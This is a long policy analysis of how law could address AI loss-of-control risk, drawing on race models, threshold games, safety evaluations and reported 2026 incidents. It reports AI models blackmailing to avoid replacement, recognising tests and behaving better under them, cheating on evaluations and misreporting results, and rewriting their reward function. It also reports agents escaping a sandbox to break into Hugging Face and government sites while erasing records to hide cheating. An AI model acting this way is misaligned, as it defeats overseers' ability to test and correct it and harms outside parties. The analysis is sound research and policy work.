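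The 33% figure is a poor guide to loss of control. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in this model only because welfare is defined as the developers' own average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the developers share the setback, and the results for a close prize still held. But that version still leaves out the welfare of people outside the race. If it were included, regulation would start to help at a far lower risk.

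Regulators can reward safe developers as well as punish unsafe ones. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that punishment can reduce innovation through over-regulation, while in several scenarios rewards speed up development without that side effect.

People do not play these games exactly as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar race for money. Unsafe moves covered 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one,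 and players who fell behind took more risks. If companies behave similarly, making a developer bear more of its own risk may improve safety less than preventing its rivals from gaining a lead through unsafe development.

A rule can also limit speed directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and treats it as the top of a range. Making every lab spend 25% of its computation on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance to about 54%. A common limit on the share of computation spent on making models more capable, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers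 the chance to about 4%.

The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that safety research keeps progressing during the extra months. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a shared limit, because its rivals slow down only partially.

### Games with a hidden threshold

The race models mostly assume that developers know how dangerous their work is. Economists studying climate negotiations have tested how people behave when they know that crossing some threshold will cause a catastrophe but don't know where the threshold is.

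Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

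Groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe 18 times out of 20, even when they didn't know exactly how much money they would lose. Of the 20 groups that didn't know it, 16 bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all four suffered it. Groups bought a little over 150 chips on average when they knew the threshold and fewer than 80 when they didn't. In the groups that didn't know it, most students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

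The payoffs explain this. When the group knows the threshold and is one chip short of it, one more €1 chip saves each member €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the chip's return, a total of €0.20 for €1. The ten members together gain €2, so buying the chip benefits the group but loses the buyer money.

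A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. By this arithmetic, an individual should gain from cooperating only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by varying the width of the range, with ten groups of ten students at each width. With a range of 10 chips, four of the ten groups removed the risk completely, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 20, every group failed.

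Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer version with 240 people in groups of six. The threshold was very uncertain at first, and some groups received a warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% helped, though not reliably, and one that narrowed it to within 30% did not help.

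Nobody can locate the danger point for AI to within 10%. The games suggest that, with this much uncertainty, developers and governments would agree that they should stay clear of the danger point, promise less than that requires, and do less than they promised. Better science would help only if it could locate the point very precisely.

A penalty can work even when the catastrophe's threshold is unknown, because the law sets the point at which the penalty applies. In the students' game, a guaranteed fine of €1 for each chip short of 20 would make every purchase worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson from the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to make joining worthwhile.

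The participants were students playing for small sums, and everyone in a group had the same money and information. They also all accepted that the catastrophe was real. AI developers don't all accept that about AI, which probably makes voluntary restraint even harder.

### Gaps in coverage and shared failures

Two calculations with invented numbers show what could weaken a rule. In the first, ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A rule then halves the risk at nine of them but misses the tenth, which lowers the total to 1 − 0.995⁹ × 0.99, or 5.4%. The rule would do net harm only if the tenth developer's own risk rose from 1% to more than about 5.4%.

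That could happen if work moves to the tenth developer. But if the rule halves the risk by halving the nine developers' work, and the tenth takes over all of that work at the same risk per project, the total risk is almost unchanged. The total rises only if the work is more dangerous at the tenth developer, or if the tenth does more of it than the others gave up. A weak rule is much easier to offset. If it cuts the risk at the nine by only a tenth, the unregulated developer cancels the benefit once its own risk reaches about 1.9%.

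In the second calculation, a law requires three layers of safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a 5% chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a model that detects when people are watching it, the chance of total failure rises to about 5.1% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001).

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that figure, but reducing the shared cause from 5% to 1% would cut it to about 1.1%. A law that only counts safeguards could therefore reward companies for adding ones that barely reduce the risk.

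### How a rule could backfire

The most common objection to strict rules at home is that they let developers elsewhere take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, which it describes as advising a government to avoid rules that slow its own developers while trying to slow everyone else's. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this approach the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each country drops its safeguards for fear that others will, and all end up less secure. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules really slow innovation, and winning without safeguards makes a country safer.

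On the first point, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that small is a poor reason to give up safeguards, but it means that a country that slows down alone could soon fall behind. The evidence on the second point is mostly indirect because much of the research, as Abiri acknowledges, concerns environmental regulation. The third point is the strongest part of the reply, since a country that loses control of its own AI system gains nothing from having built it first. Lawmakers can also make moving abroad less attractive by applying a rule to everyone who sells in their market, wherever the developer is based.

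A rule could also raise risk through false assurance, if it makes people feel safe and they take less care. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds a related effect in a model where one company builds a general-purpose AI and others adapt it for particular uses. When a weak safety standard applies only to the adapters, the builder can spend less on safety because it knows the adapters must make up the difference. In one example with three adapters, two of the finished products were less safe than with no regulation. Appropriate standards for both builder and adapters removed the problem and could leave both better off. The model treats safety as a single quantity, so it doesn't cover an authority that trusts a misleading test. In the layered example, an authority that assumed the layers failed independently would put the chance of total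 failure at 0.1%, when it was about fifty times higher. Publishing what a test can't detect would reduce that danger but not remove it.

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention expect it to protect established companies and their profits. Large companies can more easily pay for audits and lawyers, and they may persuade the authority to adopt a standard they already meet. Lawmakers can spare small developers the expense by exempting them with a compute threshold, but that doesn't prevent large companies from influencing the standard. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer competitors is usually safer, so a rule that protected established companies might still lower the risk, though customers would pay higher prices. However, a standard those companies already met would not change the risk from their own development.

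A more serious problem with the same reasoning is that it could leave a single company or government in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, with nobody able to check it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and a strict licensing regime might also reduce the number of teams. None of these models includes the harm from such a concentration of power. One reply is that a rule can slow the race without reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's model, a common limit on speed lowers the risk while all three labs keep competing. Lawmakers would still have to constrain the authority itself, for example with courts that can overturn its decisions.

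The last argument against a pause is that developers can move faster than before once it ends, because chips and data centres keep accumulating while research stands still. Gan's model includes this effect. In the model, computation doubles every six months, so a lab has four times as much after a year's pause. Because of diminishing returns, it then makes progress about twice as fast from the same starting point.

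The value of the pause depends on what happens during it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, a reduction that can outweigh the effect of faster progress afterwards. Without such research, a pause could increase the danger because existing systems stay in use for longer. A government could also limit the growth of computation during the pause, or lift the restrictions in stages.

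## What controlled tests show about the safeguards a law could require

The race models assume that an authority can measure how safe each developer is. A real authority would have to infer this from tests of the AI system, how the developer trained it, an inspection of its inner workings, or a written argument that draws on all of these. Some safeguards greatly reduce bad behaviour in experiments, but nobody has shown that any of them is sufficient, and the tests that could show this are getting harder to interpret.

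### Evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It is the easiest safeguard to write into law because it produces a number that an official can compare with a limit.

Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, so that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. It may also exploit a flaw in a task and appear to have an ability it lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 QA looked online for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to decrypt the test data. Overestimating an ability is the safer mistake for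 a regulator, but someone has to read what the model did as well as its score.

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where misbehaving would help it, and count how often it misbehaves. In one of the best known, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models through invented crises, including one in which an AI agent could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Many of the models did. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, object that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The exercise showed that models can behave this way, but it is a poor guide to how often they would in ordinary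 work.

Behaviour tests are more useful for comparing models. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an early release in Anthropic's Mythos line, continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have the problem. AISI cautioned that it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

A much larger difference appeared in November 2026, when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with some gaps left in it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Taken at face value, Mythos 5.2 oversteps less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5.

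But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognised nine in ten scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. Every violation would then fall in the remaining tenth, where the rate would be 31%, not far below Mythos 5's rate.

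### When a model recognises the test

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model that recognises a test might underperform or act more aligned than it is, either to improve its chances of release or to avoid retraining that would change its values. Models now commonly recognise tests. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

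In January 2026 Apollo Research examined two early versions of Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* (Ivanov). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

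A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, so researchers have tried to measure the effect on behaviour directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the older Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

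A larger study suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

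The two results may be compatible, since peralice's extra line revealed part of the test's purpose by mentioning behaviour. If so, the model's guess about what the tester wants matters most, and a regulator can't apply a fixed correction, because that guess may make a model look better in one test and worse in another.

Even people with privileged access disagree about how much a model's good test results depend on it recognising the test. AISI (2026) and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), separately investigated a cyber test in which Mythos 5 acted against people outside the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because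 they recognised the test.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken a legal test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test fails half the time. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the official's estimate to about 5%. If it recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 98% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.8%. This is a worst case, because AISI's 96% counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and the model may not have changed its behaviour each time.

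A legal limit on misbehaviour in tests could also reward models for detecting the tests. If a developer may release a model only when it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of scenarios, a model can meet the limit by behaving better or by recognising more tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under EU law, calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise deception by the model, and safety margins. Nobody yet knows how wide a margin would be enough for a model that suspects it is being tested in nearly every test.

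Developers can partly check their tests against real use, and OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Developers can also make the tests more realistic, though this can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it, and some agents used it against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Restrictions like these make tests safer, but they may also make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested.

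Other weaknesses are easier for a law to fix. Developers used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for the models' own evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that this practice could let a misaligned model sabotage the tools meant to examine it. A law could require developers to keep a model from working on the software used to test it. It could also guarantee that tests happen. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had skipped the institute.

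### Training against deception

Developers can also train a model to deceive people less often. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI models written principles against covert action and had them reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. In o3, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

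That is about a thirtyfold reduction, and it carried over to new tasks, so it is probably the best experimental result for any of these safeguards. But the researchers could not attribute all of it to better motives. The models often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied that belief, the models acted covertly less often the more aware they were of being tested. Further probing also found remaining misbehaviour.

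Training can cause rare bad behavior that is hard to remove. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, though nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time in the new setting, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The conditions were artificial, and a company that avoided rewarding gaming might never see the problem.

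Some evidence from 2026 suggests that training can improve a model mainly on tasks that resemble tests. peralice ran Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a set of honeypots. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and hardly cheated on most of the tests. In some of them it also misreported the numbers in its own code. peralice then ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to contain exploitable flaws, and it cheated there too.

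A law could require training against deception, and on this evidence the requirement would probably do some good. An authority would still have to test whether the training had worked. It might learn more by testing for deception in settings the developer had never seen, but if the developer trains on last year's tests, the authority will gradually run out of such settings.

### Looking inside the model

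Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which may reveal things its output does not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that rate AI answers, even where the ratings were mistaken, and to hide this. They gave the model to four teams who did not know its objective. Three teams uncovered it using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not uncover the objective.

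Four teams are a tiny sample, but the result supports requiring that auditors get access to the weights and the training data, a rule a legislature could write today. It provides much weaker support for certification, because the researchers had planted the objective themselves and could tell the teams when they were right. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

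Interpretability tools have also helped detect evaluation awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how these tools showed a Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning either in its written reasoning.

Anthropic now does this kind of check routinely. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores how much awareness of the test shaped the model's behaviour. In Mythos 5.2's audit, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to connect awareness with a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, an outsider cannot tell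 how much to discount the other safety results.

Even a complete understanding of a model's insides would not settle whether the model is safe. Uuk and colleagues compare this to virology, where knowing how a virus works is not enough to predict how it will spread through a population. A regulator could reasonably order a developer to investigate an alarming internal signal, but should not treat the absence of one as proof of safety.

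### Written safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on whether safety cases make AI safer, so the evidence consists of the cases themselves and reviewers' assessments of them.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It described the risk that a misaligned model's actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

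One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects everything they do. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. Taken separately, the second and third arguments support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Like layered safeguards, the arguments reinforce one another only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, because it can distort tests of both earlier models and the new one. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

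In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because reports of models misbehaving in cyber tests had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating for the newer Mythos 5.2 but calls Anthropic's judgments about risk categories "a function of vibes".

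That criticism is fair for the final rating, but a safety case also forces a developer to write down what it is relying on, so outsiders know what to check. METR's main concern about the alignment assessment in Anthropic's later sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was evaluation awareness, and METR could raise it only because Anthropic had published its reasoning. Safety cases also depend on monitoring, and AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring are likely to change. An authority that accepted safety cases would therefore need staff who could challenge them and a way to reopen a case when one of its claims failed.

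### How strong the experimental evidence of danger is

Whether a law should require any of these safeguards depends partly on the strength of the evidence for the underlying danger. Uuk and colleagues graded that evidence in a review published in October 2026. They identified eight properties that writers on the subject consider relevant to an AI system seeking power and escaping control, and selected 19 studies that tested for them.

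Three of the researchers independently scored each study on each property it covered, for 25 ratings in all, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They asked whether the study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A finding with even one "insufficient" score counted as speculative. Otherwise, it counted as weak evidence for or against the property if most scores were cautionary, and strong evidence if most were reasonable. The researchers then repeated the exercise with stricter and more generous scoring.

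| Property | Ratings | Judgment | With strict scoring | With generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
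| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (gaming the score) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

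"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The most common weakness was realism, and no study earned the top mark for how well its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence for deception is the strongest. It kept its rating even under strict scoring, although in most of the studies researchers had prompted or strongly steered the models.

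The review's main drawback is its age. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025, and they acknowledge that models have changed since then. Their rating of situational awareness as weakly implausible is the most outdated. By December 2026, AISI had found a model that suspected it was being tested in 96% of cases. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of its own workings, but the older rating is not a good reason to dismiss evaluation awareness.

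The researchers found mostly weak evidence, although two possible biases could have made it look stronger. They favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Three of them, including the lead author, are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and would benefit more from stronger evidence.

People who consider the case stronger usually count other kinds of evidence. Dung (2025), as summarised by Uuk and colleagues, argues that AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100, that competition will lead people to build it, that aligning it is extremely hard, and that a misaligned system would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. This argument doesn't depend on any present-day model having misbehaved. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study could also weigh trends and theory as they saw fit. AISI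 also counts real incidents, which the review leaves out. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical, and compare research on scheming AI to studies of ape language in the 1970s, when researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour.

The review is the better guide to what experiments have demonstrated up to mid-2025. It is less useful for deciding when to legislate. Uuk and colleagues point out that some evidence may never become strong, because a fully realistic test would give a dangerous system a real chance to escape. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A legislature that waited until every property was rated "highly plausible" could end up acting only after the harm had occurred.

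### What developers say about the gap

The companies do not claim to have a sufficient safeguard for much more capable systems. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in reply that "Jacob is correct here", according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to solve the problem.

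In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay published under the username evhub, Hubinger wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. He expected developers to manage to train away behaviour that they can easily detect, and was worried about problems that they cannot easily detect.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises views that Christiano gave as a private citizen. Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking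 to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI systems will work out the rest themselves after that.

Company researchers could exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their products sound powerful. But they are also the people most likely to know if their company had a sufficient method, and the company would have a commercial reason to announce it. Their statements are therefore good evidence that no such method is known, though they cannot show that nobody will find one.

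### From today's models to much more capable ones

A model can pass every test and still fail in use. If it completes 1,000 independent scenarios without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in such scenarios is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million similar tasks, the model could still fail up to about 3,000 times, and one failure might be enough for strict loss of control.

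This calculation assumes that the tasks in use resemble the tests and that the model in use is the one that was tested. The second assumption fails for a more capable successor, which may have abilities the old model lacked, including better recognition of tests, and may produce work that its human overseers can't check. Running more scenarios on the old model would not show how its successor will behave.

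Engineers can predict how a bridge will carry a load that nobody has yet put on it because they have a reliable theory of steel. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how behaviour changes as models improve. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow task could make it misbehave across unrelated areas. The result surprised them, and they wrote that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such effects. Future systems may also work differently from language models, as Uuk and colleagues note, in which case text-based tests could miss the form that deception takes.

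A test of a current model can still support the narrower conclusion that a safeguard reduced a particular kind of misbehaviour in that model under the test conditions. Regulators can use such results to compare safeguards and reject those that already fail. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a developer that can't control a behaviour in today's model has no good reason to assume it will control that behaviour in a stronger one.

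Passing the tests would justify legal permission only for the tested model and roughly the uses the tests covered. The permission would lapse when the developer substantially retrained the model, gave it wider access or replaced it, and the developer would have to keep comparing test results with real use. Such a rule could lower the risk from each model, but one model's results would not entitle a developer to train a far more capable one.

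## What real incidents show

In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI showed that AI models can misbehave against real targets as well as in staged scenarios. The company was testing how well its models could hack. Without being told to, the models left the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

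The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to extreme lengths to find the solutions, which they took from Hugging Face. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

On 8 July, agents running on these models escaped containment and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, that it did not know which model was behind the system, and that it had informed law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a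 customer to check whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its network, but nobody yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had seen traces of OpenAI in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI had recognised its role 12 days after containment failed and a week after the break-in ended.

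The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and going online without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals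 could have prompted an earlier response. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that employees had warned management months before about poor monitoring during tests and were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

### Government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had made unexpected use of Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents obtained only public information and that OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) describes the access as unauthorised and places it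 in the summer, weeks or months before the disclosure. According to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026), Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research lab Transluce, found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site on 17 June. The requests included a crude hacking attempt, which failed, so "intrusion" describes this case better than it describes reading public pages. The agents were apparently trying to answer a benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying, which had nothing to do with hacking. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai", which suggests but does not prove a link to OpenAI. OpenAI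 said it was reviewing the findings. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department found no evidence of any impact.

A more serious case came from Australia, where Görgen reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Six days later the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare case.

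Some of the other activity was closer to spam. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters in September that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites as unsanctioned message boards earlier in the year, and that the company had kept quiet about it for months.

### Loss of control, or a task taken too far

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw the break-in as the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagrees. "It's not gone rogue," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thinks the model cheated to do what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts that the model had no malicious goals of its own but still calls it rogue, because hacking another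 company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

Woodward is probably right about the motive, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because loss of control does not require a model to rebel. A model that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody intended is already misaligned. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that the evaluator would not notice they had cheated. The models wrote this openly in their reasoning, so a reader could have caught them.

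Other sceptics, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), say the outcome was unsurprising because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Those safeguards normally stop a model from hacking, but the closed environment was a separate barrier that OpenAI had expected to hold. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI to raise money. That is a reason to distrust how the company describes the break-in, but not much reason to doubt that it happened, because Hugging Face had reported it five days before OpenAI said anything.

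Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends more on how that term is defined than on whether the agents were "rogue". For several days in July the agents were arguably outside anyone's control, because they were attacking another company and nobody at OpenAI knew. But regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and by 29 July it had shut down the last version of the prototype it had found running. No disclosed damage comes near the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues put the start of bounded loss of control. On their scale the break-in was a deviation, which is less severe than a bounded or strict loss of control, though it was far more serious than a deleted database. The Medicare case and the attempt on the Education Department were also deviations, and the SEC and Census cases were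 very mild ones.

### From single events to a rate

The incidents are good evidence that a failure of this kind is possible with existing models, which experiments had left open. Uuk and colleagues found no study that earned the top mark for realism, but in these incidents agents attacked real organisations that had no part in any test. They are also fairly good evidence that detection is slow. OpenAI took 12 days to recognise its part in the worst case, and more than three months passed before the Department of Education heard from Transluce.

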